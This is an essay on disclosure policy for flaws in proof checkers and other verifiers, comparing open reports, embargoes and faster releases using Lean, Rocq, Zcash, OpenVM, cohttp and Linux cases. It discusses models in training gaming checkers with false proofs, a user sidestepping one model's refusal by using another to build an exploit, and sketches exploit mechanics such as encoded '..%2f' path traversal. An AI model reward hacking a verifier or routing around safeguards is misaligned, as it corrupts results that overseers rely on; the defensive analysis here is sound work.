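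Outsiders can use a public record of bugs to decide how far to trust a tool. In *What do you think of axioms?*, a discussion on Coq's forum, one commenter pointed to the list of critical bugs and named several features that had caused soundness problems. The commenter added that people had found two critical bugs in one new feature soon after it appeared. A cautious reader could avoid the newer features. Counting entries would be a poor way to compare tools, however, because a project that keeps no list would look better than one that records its mistakes.

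Experience with old exploits may also help people recognise new ones. One of the bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a Lean programmer named Thomas, is relying on this to win. Because he had the exploit to experiment with, he could work out that Lean reports an error if someone writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code and feeds it back in, and that Lean's editor fails to display it. Anyone can automate the first test and run it on every definition in a suspicious proof.

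### How quickly the fixes come

The case for immediate publication is strongest when a fix follows within hours. De Moura's team met that standard for the Collatz bug once they had a usable report, but only partly met it for the string-slicing fault. Trail of Bits reports that a developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety problem within about 90 minutes, and that the project merged it about three hours after the firm filed its report. The remaining mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code took five days to fix. That fault was outside the kernel, so de Moura's 24-hour claim may not cover it, but it still allowed a proof of a contradiction.

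A merged fix doesn't protect people who install only finished releases. When Trail of Bits published its account on 9 September, the repair was available in a trial version of Lean 4.34.0. The finished version came out five days later, so users who avoid trial versions had to wait for the fix while a description of the exploit was public.

Rocq was slower. On 24 August the CVE register published a flaw in Rocq that let a user switch off an important consistency check inside a module, and Rocq did not fully switch it back on when the module closed (OSV, *CVE-2026-72714*, 2026). Vasilev filed a ticket with the Linux distribution Fedora the same day (*CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, 2026). Fedora closed it about six weeks later, on 6 October, after Rocq 9.3.0 became available.

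Another Rocq flaw lets a user prove that a number equals its own successor, using two axioms that are consistent with Rocq's logic. The error is in the guard checker, which is supposed to reject recursive definitions that never finish. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* lists a proposed fix that the project had not merged. In late November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) still listed no repaired version, although exploit code was public. OffSeq may have missed a later fix, but even the first delay gave an agent enough time to find and use the exploit code.

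The number of maintainers doesn't fully explain these differences. SafeVerify's author fixed Hanson's bug alone in an evening, because the tool already had the right check in the wrong place. A guard checker is harder to repair because a new rule that is too strict will reject correct proofs that people have used for years. The developers therefore have reason to test the rule on a lot of existing work before merging it.

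Publishing a flaw doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In Rocq, a user can ask for a list of the assumptions behind a proof, but because of one bug, the list doesn't show when part of the proof was built with a consistency check turned off. Coq's developers already described this bug as unfixed in version 8.20, and VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* still gives every version up to 9.2.0 as affected. But users could protect themselves, because they could read in the public entry that coqchk rejects the bad file. If the bug had been reported only in private, they would have gone without that advice for several releases.

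Open source code also doesn't ensure that people find a flaw quickly. One bug on the list entered Coq in May 2006, and the first fix came in January 2014, even though anyone could read the faulty code. AI searches may shorten such delays considerably, but they will also give maintainers more bugs to fix at once.

An hour is a realistic target for fixing a missing check in a well-staffed project. If the team is small or the fix requires a change to the logic, the finder should expect to wait weeks. If the maintainers are away for a month, as curl's were, a private report helps nobody until they return. A public warning at least lets users switch to another checker or stop accepting proofs from strangers, but publishing an exploit gives attackers a month to use it.

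### When the adversary is a model in training

Valsorda wrote about software whose attackers deliberately look for flaws. His first premise, that insight is no longer scarce, applies fairly well to the kernel bug that Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. It applies less well to the bugs Selsam found with a specialised AI and OpenAI's internal models, tools that few other people could have used. Valsorda admits in a footnote that "anyone" is an exaggeration, and expects open models to catch up in another one to three months. A private report could still provide extra time during such a gap.

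Bug reports are also easier to triage for a proof kernel than for most software, which makes open reporting more practical. A maintainer can run a reported proof of False on the current version, and if the kernel accepts it without suspicious axioms, the bug is real, whether the reporter is an expert or a stranger with a chatbot. But attackers can check their exploits the same way, and this is easiest for a model in training, because its reward depends on whether the exploit worked.

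But such a model is normally trying to prove theorems, not searching the kernel for mistakes, so it is unlikely to come across the more obscure flaws unaided. Valsorda's point that attackers don't need the report doesn't hold for those flaws.

The case for open reporting is good when training runs are cut off from the internet, because the company chooses which checker the run uses and can update it. Once a flaw is public, the company can also recheck the proofs it has already rewarded and search its logs for signs that a model exploited it. Under an embargo, only companies the maintainers chose to tell could do this, and the maintainers don't know everyone who trains on Lean. The case is weaker for agents with live web access and for companies that leave an old checker in place.

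The older practice of reporting openly also rested on the assumption that few people would attack a proof assistant on purpose. In the January thread, Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why anyone outside the AI companies should care if someone gamed a Lean proof. Böving replied that automated competitions needed protection, and that he wanted a reliable way to answer people who claimed online that Lean was broken. He also suspected that nobody had attacked Lean through crafted memory because too few people in the community had the skill and the inclination. By September, OpenAI's internal models had helped Selsam do something close to that with the reference-count bug.

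Coq's risk ratings are based on the same assumption. The developers rate one unfixed bug in coqchk as no risk because an exploit needs a specially crafted compiled file. That rating is sensible if the concern is honest users triggering the bug by accident, but a model rewarded for every accepted proof might produce such a file if its training environment lets it submit one. Maintainers who publish unfixed flaws should add a second rating for deliberate attacks.

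The Linux compromise, a public description without a reproducer, offers some protection against weaker models. It probably offers little against strong ones, since an OpenAI agent built two exploits from the issue about Lean's equality shortcut. It also hinders developers of other checkers, who need a working example to test their own programs. The maintainers could share the example privately with those developers for a few days, if they know who the developers are.

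Models may already be finding these flaws during training without help. Max, the other bettor in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported to Lean's developers by searching for them, or whether some first appeared as reward hacking. If some did, other companies training on Lean may have rewarded the same exploits without noticing, and they would need the details of the bugs to check.

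## The case for private reports and embargoes

A public report would give those companies the details they need, but every agent with web access would get them at the same time. Supporters of coordinated disclosure want the people who can repair a checker to have the details first, with enough time to prepare a fix and warn users.

### What an embargo protects

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, calls an embargo "a temporary, tactical head start for defenders". It prefers embargoes of under 30 days. If the details leak early, it tells the public immediately so that customers know about the risk.

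The company had a recent example of what happens without that head start. Copy Fail was a flaw in the Linux kernel that let any ordinary user take full control of a machine. Its finders told the kernel's developers but not the distributors, the companies and volunteer projects that package Linux for users. In late April 2026 the kernel project published the flaw in a batch of 100 CVEs, with a description that gave no sense of the danger. On 29 April the security firm Theori released a working attack, and Red Hat heard about it the same day as everyone else. Red Hat issued its first security advisory with a fix five days later, and by 12 May customers had opened 1,132 support cases. A week's private notice would probably have covered those five days.

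Red Hat made its general argument in October. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (the company's name for the flood of AI-found flaws), Fox (2026) holds that the speed at which AI finds flaws and builds exploits can't outweigh the need for a process that people run and that depends on trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish and notes that after a model finds a flaw, experts still have to confirm it, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. These experts work for different organisations and have to rely on each other to keep the flaw secret.

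In November, Space Rogue (2026), a security specialist at Semgrep, described how such notice helped his company in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*. Semgrep learned of a serious flaw a day before its planned announcement, and a team used the time to add protections to its product and write warnings for customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue warned that people remember who can't be trusted. That warning deters companies that hope to receive the next private notice, but not a stranger who finds the same flaw with a model.

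A process that people run also has limited capacity. Red Hat assessed 7,722 vulnerabilities in 2025, and in the first half of May 2026 it was assessing them at a rate of more than 17,000 a year. To reduce the load, curl now asks people to post reports of low and medium severity on its public tracker, and Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, wants other projects to adopt something similar. This weakens the case for routine embargoes, but not the case for private reports of serious flaws. A flaw that let someone get a proof of False past both the official kernel and the recommended external check, without crude tricks, would count as serious on any scale that considered the people who use the verdict.

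### How long the silence lasts

The 90-day convention began as a way to stop software companies from leaving reports unaddressed. It limits how long a flaw is kept secret, but gives little indication of how long a repair should take. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for reports of flaws, adopted a policy in 2000 of publishing after 45 days. In 2010 Google's security researchers proposed 60 days as a reasonable limit. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014, and many others copied it.

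Google Project Zero (2019) sets out the team's current rule in an FAQ that it has revised several times. If the maintainers release a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. A fix on day 20 leads to publication on day 50, and a fix on day 85 to publication on day 115. If there is no fix, the team publishes the details on day 90.

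In July 2025 the team began publishing a notice about a week after reporting a flaw. The notice states who received the report, which product the flaw affects, and when the 90 days began and will end. Willis (2025) explained that fixes often stall partway to users. For example, the maker of a chip driver may have repaired it, but the phone manufacturers that use the driver may not have included the repair yet. The notice was a trial, but Google Project Zero kept a list for 2026 as well. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

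Linux distributors allow much less time. They share unpublished flaws on private mailing lists, and Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days and recommends fewer than seven. From January to October 2026, Openwall counted 139 private reports, with a median of 6.73 days between the private message and the public one. The number of reports rose from three in January to 22 in October. The longest gap was almost 58 days, for a report that the public post eventually labelled "AI slop" and whose sender had asked for 90 days.

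AI companies have had to write rules for flaws that their own models find. OpenAI's policy of June 2025 keeps reports private by default and sets no fixed deadline, because the company expected models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to repair. Anthropic set a limit in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws. It promised to publish the reports behind the announcement within 135 days of notifying the maintainers (the usual 90 days plus 45). In the meantime it posted cryptographic hashes of the reports, which are short fingerprints that reveal nothing about the reports but can later prove that they already existed.

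None of these limits suits a proof checker well. Ninety days is far too long for a bug that Lean's developers can repair in an hour. The distributors' limit fits better, partly because it is meant for cases where a fix is ready or nearly ready and still has to reach users.

### When a false proof can create money

The best precedents for keeping a verifier flaw secret come from cryptographic proof systems. A program called the prover produces a short proof that it carried out a computation correctly, and a verifier checks the proof without repeating the computation. The digital currency Zcash uses such proofs to show that a private payment creates no new money, without revealing the amount.

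In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered that the public parameters of Zcash's original proof system contained elements that should not have been there. A dishonest user could use them to bypass a consistency check and produce a convincing proof of a false statement, and so create coins from nothing. Because Zcash hides amounts, nobody would have recognized the payments as forged.

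The company told very few people. It removed the file containing the extra elements from public view and used accidental deletion as a cover story. It included the repair in Sapling, an already planned upgrade that replaced the old proof system in October 2018. In November the company privately warned Horizen and Komodo, two other currencies built on the same design. It told the public in February 2019, eleven months after the discovery, and said it had found no evidence of counterfeiting.

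As far as anyone knows, the secrecy worked. If the company had announced the flaw immediately, people could have forged money for as long as the old system was running, and no later correction could have identified the forged coins. But the company had to lie to its own users to keep the secret, and the flaw stayed hidden for months in a design that other cryptographers could study. A maintainer planning to do the same today would have to assume that someone else's AI tool might read the design.

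The embargo on the 2026 OpenVM flaw, which let a dishonest party forge an equation, was more ordinary. Chaliasos and Pham had first tried general-purpose models on the code. The models labelled several findings critical or high, but none was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham then ran their own auditing tool for more than nine and a half hours, and it found the real flaw. A quick human check was enough to show that the finding should be taken seriously.

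The flaw was a missing check on something the prover supplies. The verifier computes a value f in a large finite number system and needs to know whether f stands for 1. The full test raises f to the power

h = (p¹² − 1) ÷ r

where p and r are constants of the system, and sees whether the result is 1. The library also accepted a scaling factor from the prover. Such a factor is harmless if it comes from a smaller number system inside the large one, because raising it to the power h always gives 1. The library didn't properly check where the factor came from, so a dishonest prover could choose one that cancelled whatever was wrong with f.

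The finders published on 17 July, after the fix, and reported that as far as they knew, every partner building on OpenVM had upgraded. Lean's developers could not say the same of their users, because anyone can download Lean without registering. The OpenVM soundness bug was also in an add-on library, so it could affect only programs that used that library.

Verifiers can protect money even when nobody treats them as security software. Cvc5 is a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. Several tools use it to check the kind of program that digital currencies rely on. They use cvc5 to search for an input that would break the program, and if it reports that none exists, they declare the program safe. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a case in which cvc5 wrongly reported that 2a + b = 4 had no solution. Cvc5 had restricted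 a and b to 0 or 1, which would make the sum at most 3. The problem contained no such restriction, and a = 2, b = 0 is one of many solutions.

The company TBTL found the bug while testing its own tool and fixed it by moving six lines of code. The cvc5 project merged the change in public on 27 February 2026, with a five-line example that triggered the bug. TBTL mentions no embargo in its account, although another tool, the open-source version of Picus, used the same faulty part of cvc5. A few days of private notice would have let the makers of Picus recheck programs they had declared safe before the bug became public.

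### What an embargo on a proof checker would involve

If a researcher privately reports a new way to prove False in Lean's kernel, other checkers' developers should receive the full exploit almost as soon as Lean's own developers do, because they need to test whether their programs accept it too. Lean4lean had copied one of July's bugs, and nanoda also accepted one of September's false proofs. If one project published its fix before the others, anyone could read it and attack the rest. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures that involve several parties, as people use AI tools to audit the same basic code.

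Owners of benchmarks and proof competitions need less information. Openwall's rules tell reporters to consider what reasonable action the recipients could take during the embargo. A benchmark owner can postpone announcing results and reserve computing time for a recheck, and needs only a date to do so. A message saying that a new Lean release on Thursday will require a recheck reveals very little about the flaw, so fewer people have a working exploit.

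Someone still has to decide who gets the message. In May 2026 the maintainers of Wasmtime, a program that runs code in a protected environment, discussed a list open to anyone with a plausible production use. Bytecode Alliance (2026) records one maintainer calling the idea reasonable. For a proof checker, the list could include people who judge untrusted proofs, such as the owner of a bounty site. It would leave out a mathematician who relies on someone else to run the checker, but that person could do little before the fix anyway.

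An embargo on a kernel bug should last at most seven days, and two or three will often be enough. Writing the fix may take an hour, but volunteers who maintain other checkers need time to read their email, and the team has to build a release. A flaw like the one in Rocq's guard checker would take longer to fix than any acceptable embargo allows. In that case, the maintainers could publish a warning after seven days that tells users which kinds of proof to distrust, and withhold the working exploit until they have a fix.

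An embargo makes no sense once a false result is public. Kumar's file had been public for three days by the time anyone diagnosed the Collatz bug, so keeping the cause secret would have protected little. He could have sent the whole file to Lean's developers before publishing it, without knowing which part of Lean had failed. But Lean had no published way to send them a file privately, as Brossard complained.

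Maintainers can do much of the rechecking of old results during an embargo, which partly answers the previous section's objection that an embargo postpones this work. Rechecking even Mathlib is quick, so they could run the repaired kernel over every large public library and announce the outcome along with the flaw. Users would then have to recheck only their private work and the few projects too large to finish in time. The maintainers should also announce which versions wrongly accept the exploit, which external checkers reject it, what a suspicious definition looks like, and what command to run. They should also state whether anyone has found a real result that depended on the flaw, since most readers will want to know that first.

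When an embargo ends, Openwall's rules require the reporter to publish enough detail for outsiders to repair their own software, but allow a separate exploit to be held back for one to 30 days. The delay should roughly match the time others would need to write an exploit. For a proof kernel in late 2026, that favors a short delay within this range, since an OpenAI agent built two exploits from a public issue.

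An early notice like Project Zero's would help mathematicians and benchmark owners, who could wait a few days before announcing a surprising result. But such a notice is riskier for a small program than for a web browser. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that the author's agents could locate a flaw in a web library when he told them roughly what it was about. A notice that names Lean's kernel narrows the search to a small amount of code, so a safer version would name only the project and the date of the next release.

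### When a laboratory on the list trains on the checker

Companies that train models to write Lean proofs have a good reason to want early notice, because a training run may reward false proofs for as long as it uses a faulty checker. But a company given early notice would also have an exploit that could raise its own benchmark scores, and it would know before its competitors that some of their results might be wrong. It could fix its own training first and say nothing about the models it had already released.

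The company could also accidentally teach its models the exploit if an engineer pastes the report into an internal model whose notes reach agents working on proofs. Open-source developers overwhelmed by reports already ask public language models for help with flaws that are still under embargo.

Linux distributors compete with each other too, so Openwall's rules limit how members can use and share reports. Members may use a report only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare extreme cases, to protect the infrastructure that matters most to those users' security. They may share it only with colleagues who need it for one of those purposes and who accept the same terms. A member who breaks the rule must tell the list urgently and investigate how far the information spread. Applicants must show that they have fixed security flaws promptly for at least a year, and existing members discuss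 their applications in public.

An embargo rule for verifiers would let a named team at the laboratory pause a training run or replace the checker. The team would not be allowed to put the report into prompts, training data or any system that the laboratory's research agents can read. The rule should also forbid the laboratory from publishing proofs or benchmark scores checked only with the faulty version while the embargo lasts. This condition would remove the most obvious commercial advantage, and outsiders could check compliance from the publication dates.

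Even so, the maintainers would do better to send laboratories the publication date and, if possible, a repaired program without its source code. An engineer wouldn't discover the flaw by accident that way, though a determined laboratory could work it out by comparing the old and new programs. Laboratories can wait until publication to search their logs for past exploitation, since the logs won't change in the meantime. A laboratory that maintains its own checker would need the details earlier, under the stricter terms.

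No membership rule solves the problem when the laboratory itself finds the flaw, as OpenAI did with several of the Lean bugs, because the laboratory then knows first and decides when the embargo begins. OpenAI has no fixed deadline. That may be sensible for a complicated flaw in somebody else's web server, but the company could gain from waiting when the flaw is in a checker it trains on. It should report such a flaw within a day or so of confirming it, and could post a hash of the report at once, as Anthropic did with its findings. Anyone could later compare the date of the hash with the dates of the company's own results. However, posting the hash would be voluntary, and a company that meant to exploit a flaw would have no reason to do it.

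### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of software and connected devices, probably covers few proof checkers. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to a national security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so an embargo can stay in place, though more people will know about the flaw.

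Free software that nobody supplies as part of a business falls outside the regulation. Organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use fall into a middle category, the open-source steward. The Lean FRO might qualify, because companies use Lean in their products. Stewards have lighter duties and can't be fined, but they have to report actively exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. Read literally, the 2024 text imposes this duty on stewards only from December 2027. A company that sold a product containing Lean would count as a manufacturer, and manufacturers have had to report such flaws since September.

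The definition of active exploitation matters more for AI training. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. When a model games a checker during training, the company owns the system and started the run, and it is hard to say who the malicious actor would be. The reporting duty therefore doesn't seem to cover this case, which is the one that worries people most about verifiers, even if the company sells software in Europe. A person who used a false proof to collect a bounty from someone else's website would fit the definition much better.

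### The embargo that lasted four hours

Opponents of embargoes point to what followed Copy Fail. Security researcher Hyunwoo Kim found two related flaws in Linux, later known together as Dirty Frag. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, he reported them privately to the kernel's maintainers on 29 and 30 April 2026 and sent patches to the public mailing list for networking code. On 7 May he sent the details and an exploit to the distributors' private list and asked for a five-day embargo, but it lasted just under four hours, according to Openwall's record.

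That day a person using the name SiCk had published an exploit for one of the flaws. SiCk (2026) explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that it came from the public fix. Another researcher had remarked publicly that the fix looked like Copy Fail, so SiCk read it, recognised the weakness and wrote the exploit, without any contact with the people under embargo. Red Hat later wrote that somebody had leaked the details early, but by SiCk's account this exploit, at least, did not depend on a leak. James (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, replied on the same list that the case showed how quickly people now turn a fix into an exploit.

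This was bad for users, because Kim had to publish everything while one of the two flaws still had no patch. The distributors had received a few hours' notice, though a partial fix had been visible for about a week. A week later, another embargo on a Linux flaw, planned to last until 20 May, ended in less than three and a half hours.

Defenders of embargoes can reply that the flaw had already been exposed when this one began. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository, but it has made exceptions for the Linux kernel's unlabelled fixes. It also tells reporters to wait for the kernel team's fix before contacting distributors. Those customs led to Kim's order of events. The remedy would be to write the patch in private and publish it with the warning.

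OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web, uses private reports and embargoes. Openwall lists three OpenSSL embargoes in the first half of 2026. Each lasted about two weeks and ended on the day OpenSSL's developers had planned. The record can't show whether any attacker had found those flaws independently, but the process didn't leak them. Lean's developers could copy this process fairly easily, since a kernel fix is usually small and only a few people have to review it.

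Even Valsorda, who thinks confidentiality matters much less now, suspects that attackers have as much trouble as defenders in sorting real flaws from false alarms. If so, a confirmed report would spare attackers that work, and keeping it private for a week hinders them. This argument is weaker for proof kernels, where anyone can test a suspected exploit at once, though a private report still keeps attackers from knowing where to look.

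Developing a fix privately can't protect users after its release. Once the fix is out, an attacker can compare it with the old code, as SiCk did, while people who install updates slowly still run the old version. A long embargo before the release shortens the time users are exposed only if distributors and benchmark owners use it to prepare their own updates.

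## The case for releasing fixes faster

SiCk wrote an exploit from a public fix alone and published it before users had a complete repair. Some maintainers conclude that they should shorten the time between a fix becoming visible and users running it.

### The cohttp fix

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private Slack message, by way of the trading firm Jane Street, reporting a flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found. The official advisory, OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), dates the report to 11 August.

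The flaw let an attacker read files outside a website's shared folder. In a file path, ".." means "go up one folder", so a server has to remove such steps from a request before it looks for the file. Cohttp removed them too early, while parts of the request were still encoded. If an attacker wrote each slash as "%2f", cohttp would leave "..%2f..%2f" in place because it treated the text as part of a single folder name. It then decoded the text into a path that led outside the shared folder. The repaired version decodes the request first.

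Before he examined the patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked Fable to look for similar problems in the same code. Fable refused because Anthropic blocks such work for people outside Glasswing, its access programme for selected defenders. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems. His agent then built a working exploit against a server on his own machine in under a minute. Fable's refusal delayed him only a little and would not have delayed an attacker any longer.

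On 14 August he made the fix public, without drawing attention to it, so that more people would review it. He normally expects review to take a few days, with a release within a week or two. About ten minutes after he made the fix public, his own website began receiving requests containing encoded ".." steps. He took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code for security fixes.

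The timing is suggestive, but scanners have sent such requests to web servers for years, and his timeline doesn't include how often his site had received them before. The exploit he built in a minute is better evidence, because his agent had only a rough idea of where to look and anyone reading the public fix would have known much more.

The finished release, version 6.3.0, came out on 20 August according to the advisory, so the fix was visible for six days before most users could install it. KIberblick's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026), a German account of the case, gives the gap as two weeks, contrary to the advisory's dates. The open review did attract help, and the release announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credits a co-author and three reviewers.

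Even the release did not get the fix to everyone. *CVE-2026-82481*, a page in the Debian Linux security tracker, lists the cohttp packages in both the stable and development versions as vulnerable, with no fixed package available.

### Getting a fix to users sooner

Google has started building very small updates into Chrome so that fixes reach users before they appear in the public code. Madhavapeddy says OCaml's maintainers can't do the same, because they don't control the machines that run their software. A reader's comment under Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) sums up his proposals for smaller projects as private development, continuous shipping and virtual patching.

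Private development means writing and reviewing the fix where outsiders can't see it, then publishing it with the release. For cohttp, that would have removed the six-day gap, though fewer people might have reviewed the fix. Continuous shipping means releasing each fix when it is ready, without waiting for a scheduled version. Virtual patching means blocking the attack before it reaches the faulty program. For example, a company that relays a website's traffic could reject every request containing "..%2f" while the site's owner prepares to update.

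WordPress, the software behind a large share of websites, tried most of this in July 2026. Two of its flaws, used together, let a stranger take over a site without a password. WordPress released the fixes on 17 July and started automatic updates. Wordfence, which makes a firewall for WordPress, left the technical details out of its notice, *PSA* (2026), while sites updated. It released firewall protection the same day, according to its *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

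The first attack still came quickly, as the title of UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* indicates. Securonix's *One missing array element inside wp2shell* reports that two teams reproduced the full attack over the weekend. Other people used AI to compare the old and new code and posted working exploits before most administrators had updated. Automatic updates that take a day would therefore have been too slow for some sites. A firewall rule is useful in those first hours because its maker can distribute it without changing the site's software.

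PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, asks whether projects should hold back a patch until most users have had a realistic chance to install it. It also suggests disguising the reason for a change, for instance by calling the fix an optimisation or a routine cleanup. Disguising fixes would be a bad policy for a proof checker, because its users need to know which results to recheck.

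### What the exploitation figures measure

*M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's security company Mandiant, puts the average time from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation at minus seven days, counting only flaws that attackers did exploit. The negative figure means that, on average, exploitation came before the patch. Madhavapeddy, who cites the report, gives the same average as about 63 days in 2018–19 and below zero since 2024.

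The average time from patch to attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 100 days before it. The average is (9 × 3 − 100) ÷ 10 = −7.3 days. Faster delivery could have prevented the nine later attacks, but only finding the flaw sooner could have prevented the other. So the figure shows that attacks before a patch have become important, but it doesn't measure how much users would gain from quicker releases.

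More relevant evidence comes from the security company Sysdig, which measured the time from a public advisory to the first attempted attack in two cases. For marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, it was about nine hours, even though nobody had published exploit code. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it was 20 hours. These cases made news because they were fast, so they show what attackers can do but are weak evidence of how quickly they attack a typical flaw.

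VulnCheck measures a different interval, between the publication of a flaw's CVE and its first known exploitation. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites its finding that 884 flaws had their first known exploitation in 2025, and that attackers exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE was published. But a CVE can be published well after the fix. The CVE for the Collatz bug appeared 23 days after the fix, so an attack on an out-of-date copy of Lean two weeks after the fix would have counted as exploitation before publication.

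CVE numbers are also taking longer to arrive. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says GitHub used to assign them to his project's flaws in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks (quoted in Willison 2026). If other projects have the same delays, VulnCheck's percentage will rise even if attackers get no faster.

Most flaws never appear in these figures. By the end of 2025, VulnCheck had confirmed exploitation of only about 1% of that year's CVEs. But a maintainer can't tell in advance which flaws will be exploited. VulnCheck's count, like the estimate for Hulin's bug, also leaves out gamed benchmarks.

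### Fixes that no release contains

Sometimes a project fixes a flaw but never ships the fix. Developers make changes in a main branch, the working copy of the code, and then copy selected changes into the versions that people install, which is called backporting. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security looks for security fixes that maintainers forgot to backport, and described his results to Bressers (2026) in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*.

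He found that maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. The description of the change often included the security advisory's number, which is how he found the most serious cases. In small projects, maintainers have to copy the fix to old versions by hand, because only they know which versions they still support, and people forget to do it. Some projects had a label to start the process automatically, but maintainers never applied it or the automation didn't work.

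Nisimi said that his scans of public projects had produced thousands of results. Some may be harmless, but the method takes little effort and an attacker can use it just as easily. The results are also a good reason not to rely on the date of a fix, because these projects fixed their flaws quickly, yet people who installed the latest release still got them.

Lean's developers avoided this with the Collatz bug by releasing a patch the same day. But according to the CVE entry, every version before 4.32.2 has the flaw, so people on an older series such as 4.28 can't get the fix through a small update to their version. WordPress fixed three series at once, with versions 6.8.6, 6.9.5 and 7.0.2, so a site on 6.8 could install the fix without taking on everything else that had changed since.

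### Whether maintainers can keep up

Rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Craig-Wood says that about three-quarters of the reports contain something that needs attention. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, registered 13 CVEs in 2023 and 141 in the first nine months of 2026, and cites AI as the main reason for the increase. People who call for faster releases are asking more of maintainers who already have far more to fix.

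Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), described one such week in *Daniel's week October 24, 2026*. About ten new reports were arriving each day, and he spent most of the week sorting, fixing and dismissing them. The team had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with, and because it had decided to handle minor flaws in public, it would open at least 13 proposed fixes on one Monday. Handling these flaws in public saves the team work, but it leaves descriptions of them in public until the next release, which is the gap that Madhavapeddy wants to close.

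Pesoli and his co-authors use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding and fixing such flaws. They argue that AI has made it cheap to produce suspected flaws, so the shortage is now in checking them, reviewing patches and preparing releases. Their model can be written as

cost per accepted fix = (search + validation + patch preparation + maintainers' review) ÷ (reports × share that are real vulnerabilities)

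Anthropic submitted 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6's examination of the Firefox browser, and 22 of them, about one in five, led to accepted vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check a report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Under those assumptions, checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. They put the search cost of another Anthropic campaign at no more than about $417 to $833 per finding, so even at the low end, checking costs about as much as a cheap search.

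Faster releases don't help users until somebody has written a fix. The security company Wiz reported a serious flaw in PHP, the language WordPress is written in, on 24 August, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces. PHP's team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released the fix on 21 October. Nearly half of those 58 days passed before anyone started on the fix.

A small team can release fixes much faster. In *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process* (Bluhm, 2026), a developer of the operating system OpenBSD says that his project can go from report to release in hours. Companies take longer because of quality checks, weekends and holidays. The developer also says that testing the stable version is hard. OpenBSD keeps the work manageable by repairing only its two most recent releases.

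Developers of proof kernels are in an unusually good position to release fixes quickly. Bug reports take little effort to check, and repairs are easier to test than those to an operating system, since developers can run the new kernel over Mathlib and see whether it rejects any valid proofs. Releasing fixes quickly is therefore easier for Lean than the Firefox figures suggest. Those figures are a better guide for graders, where someone has to decide whether the test or the answer is wrong, and for repairs that change the logic, such as the one to Rocq's guard checker.

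Users may also have good reasons to wait. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes the case for "cooldowns", or deliberate delays before installing new versions. Attackers sometimes slip malicious code into an update, and security companies often detect it within days, so waiting is estimated to cut exposure to such attacks by 80–90%. But a laboratory that applied a week's cooldown to Lean would have spent that week using a checker with a public exploit. It would do better to exempt patch releases that contain only a soundness fix, because an engineer can read the few changed lines before installing them.

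### Why benchmarks and training runs keep old checkers

Lean's developers can publish a repaired version within a day, but a benchmark that still uses last year's version will still have the flaw. Benchmark owners pin versions because upgrading Lean also means upgrading Mathlib, whose contributors regularly rename theorems and reorganise the library. A problem written for one version may not load in the next, and a correct proof may fail because it uses a theorem's old name. Upgrading also affects models, since they learned the names that were common in their training data.

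Frequent fixes make benchmark results harder to compare. Lean put out four releases with soundness repairs between 22 July and 14 September 2026. A benchmark owner who installed each one would have tested models under different rules in August and September. Staying on the old version avoids this, but the checker may then accept false proofs, which are easy to miss because they look like any other success.

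Suppose a model proves 300 of a benchmark's 500 problems under an old version of Lean and 285 under a new one. The 15 lost proofs might all have been exploits, or they might have been valid proofs that used theorems since renamed, and the two scores alone don't show which. Changing versions also makes it harder to tell whether a newer model is better, because part of any difference in scores may come from the change.

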